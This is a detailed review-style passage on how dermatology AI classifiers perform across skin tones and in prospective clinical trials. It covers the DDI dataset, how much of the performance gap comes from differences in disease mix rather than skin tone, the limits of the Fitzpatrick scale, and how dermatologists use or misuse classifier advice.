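Daneshjou and colleagues at Stanford (2022) built the Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) set to measure how classifiers perform on darker skin. They chose its 656 photographs from Stanford's clinics, where staff photograph every lesion before a biopsy, usually with a clinic smartphone held about six inches away. They began with Black, Hispanic and Latino patients who had a biopsy between 2010 and 2020. Two dermatologists determined each patient's skin type from the notes of an in-person visit, the lesion photograph and, if there was one, a portrait.

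For each lesion on type V–VI skin, the team then looked for a lesion with the same diagnosis on type I–II skin. The two patients had to be of the same sex, within ten years of each other in age, and diagnosed in the same three-year period so that the phone cameras were comparable. If no such patient existed, the team accepted a similar diagnosis, such as one non-melanoma skin cancer in place of another, to keep the share of cancers equal. They did not match the images of type III–IV skin, which they had collected along the way.

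| Skin type | Images | Benign | Malignant | Malignant, common diseases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I–II | 208 | 159 | 49 | 42 |
| III–IV | 241 | 167 | 74 | 65 |
| V–VI | 207 | 159 | 48 | 16 |

The team counted a disease as uncommon if fewer than 1 person in 10,000 gets it. The uncommon cancers include Kaposi sarcoma, cancers that have spread to the skin, and mycosis fungoides, a lymphoma that often looks like a rash. The last column shows that the lightest and darkest groups have almost the same number of cancers but very different kinds, which matters for the dispute over what the test found.

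Like other biopsy-proven collections, DDI has harder benign lesions than an ordinary clinic sees.

### Three classifiers and three dermatologists

The team tested three programs. ModelDerm, which anyone could use online, was trained on photographs of white and Asian patients. HAM 10000 was trained on the 10,015 dermoscopic images from the 2018 ISIC contest. DeepDerm was the reconstruction of the 2017 Stanford network. Its training data included images from the same sites as DDI, so a poor result from DeepDerm is unlikely to be due to an unfamiliar hospital.

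Three dermatologists with 5, 9 and 27 years of experience also judged each photograph as benign or malignant. The table gives AUCs. The doctors' AUC is based on how many of the three voted "malignant" for each photograph.

| | Own test images | All of DDI | Types I–II | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
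| Dermatologists | – | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

All three programs and the doctors had AUCs 0.09 to 0.15 lower on the darkest skin. Each AUC has a margin of error of nearly 0.1 either way, so no single gap is certain, though all four are in the same direction.

The programs' performance fell far more between their own test images and DDI's lightest skin than between DDI's lightest and darkest skin. DeepDerm's AUC fell by 0.27 in the first comparison and by another 0.11 in the second. The difficult benign lesions probably explain much of the first drop. HAM 10000 was also tested on ordinary photographs after training only on dermoscopic images.

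At the thresholds the developers had set beforehand, the differences were larger. DeepDerm flagged 34 of the 49 cancers on skin types I–II and 11 of the 48 on types V–VI. ModelDerm flagged 20 and 6. On the darkest skin, DeepDerm flagged 32% of benign lesions but only 23% of cancers, so a "malignant" result there made cancer less likely. HAM 10000 classified nearly every lesion as benign, whatever the skin tone, because its threshold did not carry over to the new images.

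The dermatologists' majority vote caught 41 of the 49 cancers on the lightest skin but only 19 of the 48 on the darkest. (The paper's text gives sensitivities of 72% and 59%, but the reported significance test fits the 84% and 40% in its table.) Daneshjou and colleagues suggest that cameras' colour settings, the difficulty of photographing redness on dark skin and a shortage of dark skin in textbooks may contribute to the gap. The dermatologists saw only photographs, and the team makes no claim about how well dermatologists diagnose patients in person. But many training sets take their labels from dermatologists looking at photographs, and if those labels are wrong more often on dark skin, a network trained on them learns the mistakes.

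Rulers and ink marks, which had caused errors in other classifiers, don't explain DeepDerm's failure on dark skin. DeepDerm was wrong more often on images with these markings, but they were less common in the type V–VI images.

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) used the DDI predictions of ModelDerm and DeepDerm to test whether a second program would catch the first one's mistakes. They compared how often both programs were wrong about the same image with how often that would happen if their errors were unrelated. The observed rate was 8.2 percentage points higher than expected on skin types V–VI and 1.5 points lower on types I–II. A second program was therefore least useful to patients with dark skin, for whom the first also did worst. Two of the dermatologists shared errors even more often than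 the programs did, but about equally across skin tones.

### What retraining repaired

Daneshjou and colleagues next fine-tuned DeepDerm and HAM 10000 on DDI. They trained on 60% of the images, used 20% to choose the best version and tested on the remaining 20%. They repeated this with 20 random splits. DeepDerm's average AUC rose to 0.72 on types I–II and 0.74 on types V–VI, and HAM 10000's rose to 0.74 and 0.77. The gap between skin tones closed, and both programs did at least as well as the dermatologists. The team could not retrain ModelDerm because they had access only to its online version.

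This is encouraging, but the test used more photographs from the same clinics, and each test split held only about ten cancers per skin group. The paper doesn't say whether the team kept each patient's photographs on the same side of the split. An earlier version of the dataset had 440 images of 390 patients, so a few patients probably appeared in both training and test images. The AUC of 0.74 is also still well below the 0.88 DeepDerm scored on its own test images.

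The team also tried three training methods meant to even out a network's performance across groups without adding new images. One of them, GroupDRO, concentrates training on whichever group currently has the largest errors. The other two train the network to represent images from different groups in similar ways. None helped on the darkest skin, where the AUCs were 0.50, 0.48 and 0.45. Daneshjou and colleagues took this as further evidence that the problem was the lack of diverse training images. That inference is weaker than it looks, because the training images had no skin type labels. The team grouped them by source instead, so the methods had no way to even out performance across skin tones.

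### Missing skin tones or different diseases

Daneshjou and colleagues attribute the performance gap between light and dark skin mainly to the training data. DeepDerm and HAM 10000, which were trained on predominantly white patients, did worse on dark skin even when the team excluded uncommon diseases. ModelDerm, which was trained on more varied patients, did not. Fine-tuning on diverse images closed the gap for DeepDerm and HAM 10000.

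More images of dark skin might not be enough if the labels also depend on skin tone. Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026), in *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, audited SkinCon, a dataset in which annotators mark visible signs such as redness. Within the same disease, the odds that an annotator marked redness on dark skin were 0.17 times the odds on light skin. If annotators marked redness in 60% of light-skinned patients with a disease, that ratio would mean they marked it in about 20% of dark-skinned patients. A model trained on these labels reproduced the pattern on new images.

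Other researchers put more weight on the diseases. A gap between two groups of patients can arise even if skin tone has no effect at all. Suppose that a classifier catches 90% of common cancers and 30% of uncommon ones, on every skin tone. With DDI's own numbers of cancers, the result would be:

| | Types I–II | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|
| Common cancers caught | 37.8 of 42 | 14.4 of 16 |
| Uncommon cancers caught | 2.1 of 7 | 9.6 of 32 |
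| All cancers caught | 39.9 of 49 (81%) | 24 of 48 (50%) |

Anyone who compared only the bottom row would see a gap of 31 points and might conclude that the classifier couldn't read dark skin.

*Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025) is the main evidence that this happens in practice. The team, from Google and Stanford, trained a program on 41,290 cases and tested it on 2,500 cases from 22 clinics around San Francisco that were not in its training data. Most were rashes, infections and other everyday complaints. They counted an answer as right if the program's top three diagnoses included the one preferred by a panel of three dermatologists. The program was right on 74% of the cases photographed by clinicians and 71% of those photographed by patients, compared with 83% of cases from its original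 sources.

The team then used a regression to estimate how each feature of a case related to the chance of a correct answer, holding the others constant. Age, sex and skin type were not associated with errors, but several disease categories were. Next they resampled the new cases so that each disease was as common as in the training data. Accuracy rose to 84% on the clinicians' photographs and 79% on the patients', which closed most of the gap without any change to the program. Retraining only the program's last layer, with extra examples of diseases that were rare in the original training data, raised accuracy on the new cases without resampling to 86% and 84%.

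The finding about diseases is solid, but the one about skin type is not. Only 53 of the clinicians' cases and 10 of the patients' cases had skin of type V or VI. The preprint that Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2024) had posted earlier breaks down the accuracy on clinicians' photographs:

| Skin type | Program | Stanford dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| I–II | 67% | 75% |
| III–IV | 66% | 78% |
| V–VI | 62% | 80% |

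The program's true accuracy on types V–VI could be anywhere from 49% to 74%, so a large gap could have gone unnoticed. The dermatologists' lead over the program grew from 8 points on the lightest skin to 18 on the darkest. This may be chance, but it is not evidence that skin tone doesn't matter. The reference diagnoses came from dermatologists looking at photographs, so any errors they made on dark skin counted as correct answers.

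Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to measure the effects of disease and skin tone separately using public data. They froze four pretrained networks and trained a simple classifier on each network's output. The team had fine-tuned one of the four, the cancer network, from ImageNet weights on the ISIC and HAM10000 images. To measure the effect of disease, they used SCIN, a collection of 6,517 photographs, mostly of rashes, infections and other conditions that are not growths. The cancer network's balanced accuracy was 0.62 on eight kinds of growth from its own archives and 0.21 on SCIN's seven categories of disease. To measure the effect of tone, they compared the best and worst of DDI's three skin groups. The difference was between 0.10 and 0.18 for the four networks. The worst group was not always the darkest, and the cancer network did worst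 on the lightest skin.

The team concluded that disease matters more than skin tone, and the result for disease is persuasive. They also checked, without needing a classifier, whether a network placed images of the same condition near each other in its internal representation. The cancer network barely did so on SCIN. Networks pretrained on a wide range of skin images did better, and ten labelled examples per category were then enough to reach most of the available accuracy. These results match the 2019 contest, where algorithms trained on eight diagnoses did badly on everything else.

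The comparison with skin tone is weaker, for reasons that Kunwor and colleagues partly acknowledge:

- The two tests use different scales. On DDI's two-way question, guessing already scores 0.5, so a gap of 0.14 is more than a quarter of the range between guessing and perfection. Measured against that range, the drop on SCIN is less than twice the tone gap, not three times.
- Each skin group had only 55 to 77 test images. The best of three noisy scores will always beat the worst, and with groups this small the difference would be around 0.12 even if tone had no effect. Their results for tone are what one would expect from no effect, and they are also compatible with a substantial one.
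- They treat DDI as a set in which the diseases match across skin tones. For cancers they don't, since 42 of 49 were common on types I–II and 16 of 48 on types V–VI.

The last problem also affects the original study, but its published percentages allow a rough correction. They imply that the dermatologists caught 10 of the 16 common cancers on types V–VI and 9 of the 32 uncommon ones. If 42 of every 49 cancers on types V–VI had been common, as on the lightest skin, the dermatologists' sensitivity would have been (42 × 10/16 + 7 × 9/32) / 49, or 58%, instead of 40%. The same calculation can be done for the two programs whose thresholds were usable.

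| Cancers caught | Types I–II | Types V–VI | Types V–VI, with the disease mix of I–II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 84% | 40% | 58% |
| ModelDerm | 41% | 13% | 22% |
| DeepDerm | 69% | 23% | 29% |

The disease mix accounts for about two-fifths of the dermatologists' gap between light and dark skin, a third of ModelDerm's and a seventh of DeepDerm's. These figures are rough because they rest on 16 common cancers on the darkest skin. But DeepDerm detected 30 of 42 common cancers on the lightest skin and 5 of 16 on the darkest, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

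For common diseases alone, the dermatologists' AUC was 0.80 on skin types I–II and 0.81 on types V–VI, so they could tell cancers from benign lesions about equally well on both. Their sensitivity was lower on dark skin because they flagged fewer lesions there, benign as well as cancerous. ModelDerm's AUC was also similar on the two groups, at 0.68 and 0.70, but DeepDerm's fell from 0.64 to 0.55 and HAM 10000's from 0.75 to 0.62.

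Neither uncommon diseases nor a lack of training images of dark skin explains the results alone. Classifiers do much worse in a new clinic than on their own test images even when the skin is light, so unfamiliar diseases and harder lesions best explain that drop. Differences in disease also explain part of the gap between skin tones. The rest of the gap is largest for the network trained most like the 2017 one, on mostly white patients, and is most likely due to the lack of training images. Collecting images of common moles on dark skin would fix only part of the problem, because most patients whose cancers these programs missed had uncommon cancers.

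### The pooled gap

*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) combined the results of six studies that reported performance by skin tone. The pooled AUC was 0.89 for skin types I–III and 0.82 for types IV–VI. At these values, a classifier would rate a random cancer as less suspicious than a random benign lesion 11% of the time on lighter skin and 18% on darker skin.

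The gap of 0.07 is smaller than those in DDI, which is reasonable because it compares broader groups. Type IV counts as dark here, so good results on type IV could hide poor ones on type VI. Tjiu and Lu also accepted indirect evidence of skin tone, such as a description of the patients as Asian or the typical skin type in a country. They put Taiwan at types III to IV, which spans their two groups. They attribute the gap to imbalanced training data, but a pooled AUC can't distinguish that from a difference in diseases between the groups. NICE has nonetheless recommended an extra review for patients with black or brown skin where English hospitals use the classifier DERM.

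### What the Fitzpatrick scale measures

All of these comparisons depend on the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by how it burns or tans in the sun and was not designed to measure skin colour. Thomas Fitzpatrick developed it in 1975, according to *Limitations of ITA for Skin Type Estimation Under Uncontrolled Imaging Conditions*. Two people with the same skin colour can burn differently. *A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective research* reports that answers to the Fitzpatrick questionnaire are only weakly associated with a visual colour scale.

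In *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, Weir, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the Fitzpatrick scale with a colorimeter, which measures skin colour directly. They examined 64 patients, with roughly equal numbers of each Fitzpatrick type. They also tested the Monk scale, which has ten colour swatches, and a Pantone guide with 138. A good scale would group patches of similar colour together and separate those of different colours. On one standard index of this grouping, where lower is better, the Monk scale scored 2.70, Pantone 7.59 and Fitzpatrick 10.59. On another index, all three scored poorly.

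Weir and colleagues ran an open-source melanoma classifier on the patients' benign lesions, and its scores differed more between shades on the Monk scale than between Fitzpatrick types. The average score was higher on Monk shades 8 and 9, near the dark end, which would mean more false alarms for those patients. An audit that grouped patients by Fitzpatrick type could underestimate this kind of bias.

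The scale has also been criticized for having finer categories for light skin than for dark. Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025) cite this criticism in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*. They trained several classifiers on different groupings of the types, found that the grouping affected the results, and argued for moving to another scale.

Replacing the labels on existing archives will be difficult. Instruments that measure pigment have to be used on the patient, as *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales* notes, so they can't be applied to old photographs. Estimating colour from the picture doesn't work well either. Weir and colleagues found almost no agreement between colorimeter readings and the colours in dermoscopic images of the same patients. Volunteers who guessed the Fitzpatrick type from dermoscopic images matched the dermatologist's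 in-person answer 56% of the time, and only 36% for type IV. DDI's labels are still Fitzpatrick types, but they are better than those in most archives because they draw on notes from in-person visits, and those notes disagreed with the reviewing dermatologists in fewer than 1% of cases.

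## Trials on patients in clinics, and doctors using the classifier's advice

The tests on diverse skin, like the contests before them, used stored photographs, and the answers did not affect any patient's care. Some research groups have enrolled patients first and then run a classifier on photographs taken at the same visit, and a few have shown the doctor its score. These studies are closer to ordinary care, though most include only lesions that a dermatologist had already found suspicious.

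### PROVE-AI: 603 lesions on their way to biopsy

In the PROVE-AI study, Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues enrolled 435 patients at a New York cancer centre's clinics in 2021 and 2022. They reported the results in *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence* (2023). All the patients had already agreed to a biopsy to rule out melanoma. The team tested "All Data Are Ext" (ADAE), a combination of 18 CNN models that won ISIC's 2020 contest. They set the threshold in advance at the score where ADAE had caught 95% of the melanomas in the contest's test images. The dermatologists biopsied every lesion regardless of its score, so all 603 lesions have a pathologist's diagnosis.

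| | Melanomas | Other lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Score above the threshold (410) | 92 | 318 |
| Score below the threshold (193) | 3 | 190 |
| All (603) | 95 | 508 |

The sensitivity was 96.8% and the specificity 37.4%. The threshold carried over well from the contest images to new patients, unlike those of several earlier classifiers. But a score above the threshold was only weak evidence of melanoma, since 22% of the flagged lesions were melanomas, compared with about 16% of all the lesions. A score below it was more useful, because only 1.6% of those lesions were melanomas. The 318 false alarms included 22 basal and squamous cell carcinomas, which needed treatment anyway.

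Before seeing ADAE's score, each dermatologist estimated the probability of melanoma. These estimates had an AUC of 0.780, compared with 0.857 for ADAE and 0.758 for the lesion's diameter alone. The comparison is unfair to the dermatologists because the study included only lesions they had chosen to biopsy, and so left out the moles they had already recognized as harmless.

The dermatologists then saw the score, revised their estimates and said what they would do if they could change the plan. They ranked lesions better, with their AUC rising to 0.816, though this was still below ADAE's own. However, their average risk estimate rose from 20% to 24%, further from the actual risk. They would have skipped 175 of the biopsies, including four on melanomas. Three dermatologists enrolled most of the lesions, and the score affected them very differently.

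| | Lesions | Melanomas | Melanomas skipped | Other biopsies spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist 1 | 389 | 23 | 0 | 141 |
| Dermatologist 2 | 91 | 26 | 4 | 20 |
| Dermatologist 3 | 56 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| All 11 | 603 | 95 | 4 | 171 |

A classifier can save few biopsies for a doctor who does few unnecessary ones. Most of the spared biopsies were Dermatologist 1's, who biopsied 17 lesions for each melanoma. Dermatologist 3 biopsied two for each melanoma, and ADAE flagged every lesion that doctor biopsied.

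All four skipped melanomas were invasive. Dermatologist 2 skipped all of them, overruling a correct warning from ADAE in three cases. ADAE missed three melanomas, two of which the dermatologists would still have biopsied.

Patients who enrol in a study may differ from those who don't, so Marchetti and colleagues also ran ADAE on 408 lesions that the clinics had biopsied in the same period without enrolling the patient. It detected all 25 melanomas, with a specificity of 34.7%, so selective enrolment probably didn't distort the result much. However, the study had only one centre, 96% of its patients were white, and none had skin of type V or VI.

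### The same classifier in eight German hospitals

*Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (Heinlein, Maron and colleagues, 2024) tested ADAE on a larger and more varied group. Eight university hospitals collected 1,910 suspicious lesions from 1,716 patients between 2021 and 2023. Doctors took six dermoscopic images of each lesion before removing it, and the program averaged its scores over the six. The team used one hospital's lesions to set a threshold with a sensitivity of at least 85%, then tested ADAE on those from the other seven.

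| | Melanomas recognized (of 653) | Other lesions recognized (of 918) |
|---|---|---|
| ADAE | 602 (92.2%) | 618 (67.3%) |
| Dermatologists | 479 (73.4%) | 760 (82.8%) |

ADAE recognized 123 more melanomas than the dermatologists and raised 142 more false alarms. The dermatologists had found all these lesions suspicious enough to remove, and the table counts only the diagnosis they wrote down beforehand. The result therefore doesn't mean that ADAE would have saved 123 patients from being sent home.

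Heinlein and colleagues also report that the dermatologist, ADAE or both were right about 623 of the melanomas and 833 of the other lesions.

| Who called the lesion melanoma | Lesions | Melanomas among them |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 543 | 458 (84%) |
| ADAE only | 359 | 144 (40%) |
| Dermatologist only | 94 | 21 (22%) |
| Neither | 575 | 30 (5%) |

The team suggests that ADAE and the dermatologist together could do better than either alone, correctly classifying up to 95.4% of melanomas and 90.7% of other lesions. No simple rule reaches both figures. If a clinic treated a lesion as melanoma whenever either one classified it as melanoma, it would catch 95.4% of the melanomas but clear only 59.4% of the other lesions. If it did so only when both classified it as melanoma, it would clear 90.7% of the other lesions but catch only 70.1% of the melanomas. To reach both figures, a doctor would need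 to know which was right in each of the 453 disagreements. ADAE was right in 217 and the dermatologist in 236.

Doctors might gain the most from the classifier by consulting it only when in doubt, though this study did not test that. On the 36 lesions where the dermatologists felt least sure, their balanced accuracy was 51%, no better than guessing, while ADAE's was 75%. On the 425 where they felt most sure, theirs was 90% and ADAE's was 82%.

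ADAE did much worse at one hospital, where it cleared only 9 of 27 lesions that were not melanoma. Heinlein and colleagues point to that hospital's older patients, larger lesions and higher share of unpigmented lesions. On unpigmented lesions in general, ADAE's sensitivity was 37.5%, compared with 87.5% for the dermatologists, though few of the melanomas were unpigmented. Algorithms in the 2019 ISIC contest had the same weakness. A hospital that buys a classifier can't tell in advance whether its patients will resemble those at the hospital where ADAE did poorly.

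### A phone classifier on suspicious moles and whole bodies

In 2023 Menzies, Sinz and colleagues reported two trials at referral centres in Australia and Austria in *Comparison of humans versus mobile phone-powered artificial intelligence for the diagnosis*. Both trials used a phone with a simple optical attachment. The diagnostic trial included 124 patients who were about to have suspicious pigmented lesions removed. In the management trial, doctors and classifiers assessed lesions over the whole bodies of 66 high-risk patients.

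The team tested a new classifier that chooses among seven diagnoses and an older ISIC algorithm that had done well in a large online reader study. The table gives each classifier's lead in diagnostic accuracy on the 172 suspicious lesions, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Against specialists | Against novices |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier | +1.2 (−6.9 to 9.2) | +21.5 (13.1 to 30.0) |
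| ISIC algorithm | −11.6 (−20.3 to −3.0) | +8.7 (−0.5 to 18.0) |

The new classifier matched the specialists, but the ISIC algorithm, which had beaten doctors on stored images, did worse than the specialists, and its result on melanoma was worse still. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the specialists recognized 61.8% of the 55 melanomas, the new classifier 50.9% and the ISIC algorithm 16.4%, or nine melanomas. The new classifier may have recognized fewer melanomas than the specialists partly because it returns the most probable of the seven diagnoses, so it can answer "mole" even when melanoma is almost as likely.

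Of these studies, the management trial came closest to a full skin examination. It covered 5,696 lesions, about 86 per patient, and only 18 were malignant. The options for each lesion were to dismiss it, biopsy it or check it again after three months. The best version of the new classifier was 0.5 percentage points less accurate than the specialists if monitoring counted as dismissal, and 0.4 points less accurate if monitoring a cancer counted as a biopsy.

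Even a 0.5% gap across 5,696 lesions is about 28 lesions, more than all the cancers in the trial. With so few cancers, accuracy mostly measures how many harmless lesions a program leaves alone, and the classifier left fewer alone than the specialists did. Harald Kittler, the trial's last author, said in MedUni Vienna's *Skin cancer diagnoses using AI* that the app tended to recommend removing more benign lesions than experts would, and that uncritical use would produce too many false positives to follow up.

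### Pooling the prospective studies

Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues searched for prospective studies of dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis up to July 2025 and found 11 that qualified, each with at least 20 melanomas. Nine tested dermatologists alone, five tested AI alone, and one tested dermatologists with AI assistance. Four months later, *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions* (Diao, Zhu and Tang, 2026) pooled mostly the same studies with a different statistical model.

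| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues | 80.9% | 75.6% |
| Dermatologists, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues | 78.6% | 75.3% |
| AI, Diao and colleagues | 75.7% | 85.9% |
| Dermatologists, Diao and colleagues | 77.3% | 79.3% |
| AI, Diao and colleagues, one result per study | 85.5% | 73.1% |
| Dermatologists, Diao and colleagues, one result per study | 87.9% | 77.9% |

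AI scores higher on both measures in the top pair, each side scores higher on one in the middle pair, and the dermatologists score higher on both in the bottom pair. Because the result depends on the choice of method, the safest reading is that AI and the dermatologists perform about equally and the data can't show which is better. In the first review, the confidence interval for AI's sensitivity runs from 63.6% to 94.5%.

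An average also hides wide differences between the classifiers, whose sensitivities ranged from 16.4%, for the ISIC algorithm on a phone, to 100%. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues averaged ten AI results from the five studies without weighting them by size. Four of the ten came from monitoring of DERM, the classifier in use in English hospitals. One of those four is based on 18 melanomas but counts as much as the PROVE-AI result, which is based on 95.

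Diao and colleagues attribute the differences between AI systems almost entirely to their thresholds, because sensitivity and false alarms rose together with a correlation of 1.00. A perfect correlation from six results more likely means that their statistical model had too little data to estimate it. Thresholds do matter, since PROVE-AI's was set to catch nearly every melanoma and the phone classifiers had no melanoma threshold. But ADAE's AUC also fell to 0.775 at one German hospital, and AUC does not depend on the threshold.

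Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues judged the risk of bias high, mainly in how the studies chose patients and ran the tests:

- Nine of the 11 enrolled only patients with pigmented, melanocytic or suspicious lesions. The review expects this to inflate sensitivity and lower specificity compared with routine care.
- Nine reduced the question to melanoma or not melanoma, although a doctor has to distinguish many diseases.
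- Nine didn't report whether the pathologist knew the dermatologist's diagnosis.

Only three studies in the review compared AI and dermatologists on the same patients. In all three, AI had higher specificity and similar or lower sensitivity. Heinlein and colleagues found the reverse, but the review left out their AI results because they ran the program on the images after collecting them. Part of the conflict comes from what each study counted as the doctor's answer. One of the three scored dermatologists on whether they recommended removal, which gave them a sensitivity of 96.6% and a specificity of 29.3%, while Heinlein and colleagues scored the written diagnosis. Doctors are more cautious when deciding about removal than when naming a disease, as Haenssle's second contest showed.

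All the classifiers in the first review were CNNs, so these results don't cover newer foundation models such as PanDerm.

### What doctors gain from advice

In most hospitals a doctor would see the classifier's output and then decide, so the doctor's performance with advice matters more than the classifier's alone. Philipp Tschandl, who had led the comparison with 511 readers, published an influential experiment on this in 2020. Pham and colleagues report that in this experiment an algorithm's advice improved readers' diagnoses, by an amount that depended on their experience and on how the program presented the advice. *Man, Machine, or Both*, a commentary on dermoscopy research, adds that doctors and program together did better than either alone and that the least experienced readers gained most. Krakowski, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, pooled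 12 such studies with 67,700 diagnoses and found the same pattern, with the largest gains among doctors who were not dermatologists.

In 2023, Julia Winkler's group, which had earlier shown the effects of ink and scale bars, reported a clinical study of 22 dermatologists. They assessed 228 lesions on 188 patients, first by themselves and then with the score from Moleanalyzer Pro. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the two reviews.

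| | Melanomas caught (of 38) | False alarms (of 190) |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists alone | 32 | 53 |
| Moleanalyzer Pro alone | 31 | 21 |
| Dermatologists with Moleanalyzer Pro | 38 | 31 |

The reviews give different sensitivities for the bottom row, 91.9% in Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues and 100% in Diao and colleagues. The higher figure is almost certainly right, because no whole number of melanomas out of 38 gives 91.9%. The average of 100% and the specificity of 83.7% does, so Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues seem to have entered the balanced accuracy in the sensitivity column. Their overall accuracy of 86.4% also fits only if the dermatologists caught all 38 melanomas.

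With the classifier's advice, the dermatologists caught all 38 melanomas, including those they had missed alone and the seven that the classifier missed. This is the best result that any study has reported for the combination, but the sample is small. If the true sensitivity were 95%, the chance of catching all 38 would still be about one in seven.

A trial from South Korea gives stronger evidence because it was randomized. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis of Skin Neoplasms* (2022), Han's team, which had run the large comparison in Seoul, randomly assigned 576 consecutive cases of suspected skin cancer to examination with or without a version of the ModelDerm classifier. Four dermatology residents and four trainees from other specialties examined the patients, some of whom had diseases that the classifier had not been trained to recognize.

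| | With advice | Without advice |
|---|---|---|
| All eight doctors | 53.9% (295 cases) | 43.8% (281 cases) |
| Trainees from other specialties | 54.7% (150 cases) | 30.7% (138 cases) |
| Dermatology residents | about 53% (145 cases) | about 57% (143 cases) |

The table shows how often the diagnosis was correct. The residents' row is calculated by subtracting the trainees from the total, and the trial found no significant gain for the residents. All of the benefit went to trainees from other specialties, whose accuracy rose with the classifier's help to about that of a dermatology resident. That would be valuable in a clinic without dermatologists, but the trial gives no reason to expect much benefit where dermatologists already diagnose the patients.

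### When the advice is wrong

Advice helps only if doctors follow it more often when it is right than when it is wrong. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study, cites earlier experiments in which experienced clinicians who felt sure of a diagnosis largely ignored the program. Inexperienced clinicians more often accepted advice that contradicted their own diagnosis, so the program's errors were more likely to mislead them. In the Korean trial, the trainees' accuracy was 12.2% lower in cases where none of the classifier's top three suggestions was correct.

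Dermatologists can be misled too, and Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020) measured how often this happens in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*. Each of 12 board-certified dermatologists diagnosed 100 stored dermoscopic images, half melanomas and half moles, without help, then saw them all again with a CNN's answer and its confidence.

With the CNN's advice, the dermatologists' accuracy rose from 65.0% to 73.6%, almost entirely because they recognized more melanomas. The CNN alone scored 81.9%, so they would have scored higher by copying all its answers. ADAE also ranked lesions better than the dermatologists who had seen its scores, so a doctor with advice doesn't always do better than the program alone.

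The dermatologist and the CNN disagreed on 37% of the images. Where the CNN was right, the dermatologists switched to its answer 46% of the time. Where the CNN was wrong, they switched 39% of the time. The difference between the two rates is too small to be sure of with 12 readers, so the dermatologists showed little ability to tell good advice from bad. They improved because the CNN was right in most of the disagreements: it was right and they were wrong on 27% of images, and the reverse was true on 10%. The expected gain is

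0.27 × 46% − 0.10 × 39% ≈ 8.5 points

which matches the rise they achieved. The same formula shows what could happen in a clinic where the classifier works less well, if doctors kept switching at the same rates.

| Disagreements where the classifier is right / wrong | Change in the doctors' accuracy |
|---|---|
| 27% / 10% of images (the experiment) | +8.5 points |
| 18.5% / 18.5% | +1.3 points |
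| 10% / 27% | −5.9 points |

The bottom row is a hypothetical case, but classifiers have lost that much accuracy when tested on new patients. DeepDerm, for example, did barely better than chance on Stanford's diverse set of images. Doctors who had learned to trust a classifier on one group of patients would have no obvious warning that it was less accurate on another.

In this experiment, the CNN's displayed confidence was a useful warning of mistakes, averaging 72% when it was right and 35% when it was wrong. The dermatologists made some use of this, since the CNN answers they adopted had an average confidence of 63%, compared with 54% for those they rejected. But when a dermatologist and the CNN made the same mistake, the dermatologist's confidence rose from 62% to 70%, and almost nobody changed a wrong answer.

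This was an online survey with stored images, and the participants were also co-authors. Winkler's dermatologists, who examined patients in person, did not miss any of the seven melanomas their classifier missed. Examining the patient may make it easier for doctors to reject bad advice, but one study with 38 melanomas can't establish this.

### From a better diagnosis to a better outcome

A more accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if it changes what the doctor does, and the change has to be worth its cost. PROVE-AI used decision curve analysis to put the two kinds of error on one scale. For a strategy that skips some biopsies, the calculation is

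net biopsies avoided = other lesions spared − w × melanomas skipped

where w is the number of unnecessary biopsies a doctor would accept to find one melanoma. A doctor who biopsies any lesion with at least a 5% chance of melanoma accepts 19 unnecessary biopsies per melanoma, so w is 19. A more cautious doctor, who acts at 2%, has a w of 49.

| Strategy | Melanomas skipped | Other lesions spared | Net, w = 19 | Net, w = 49 |
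|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Biopsy what ADAE flags | 3 | 190 | 133 | 43 |
| Dermatologists after seeing the score | 4 | 171 | 95 | −25 |

At w = 19, the dermatologists' revised decisions are equivalent to avoiding 95 biopsies, or about 16 per 100 lesions. Marchetti and colleagues conclude that these decisions were at least as good as biopsying everything for any doctor whose biopsy threshold is 2% or higher. Based on the raw counts, the break-even point is slightly higher, at 43 unnecessary biopsies per melanoma, or 2.3%. One more skipped melanoma would change it to 34 per melanoma. The gap between the bottom two rows is equally fragile, because it comes from one melanoma and 19 other lesions.

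The dermatologists' answers were also hypothetical, because they knew that every lesion would be biopsied and a wrong answer could not hurt anyone. Of the four melanomas they would not have biopsied, they chose monitoring or a further test for two, which might have caught the cancer later, and only routine follow-up for the other two. Nobody can tell how much the delay would have mattered.

In the German hospitals, ADAE's higher sensitivity would have improved diagnoses but might have changed very few decisions about which lesions to remove. Even among the lesions that both ADAE and the dermatologist considered harmless, one in 19 was a melanoma, so a doctor who removes any lesion with at least a 5% risk of melanoma would still have removed them.

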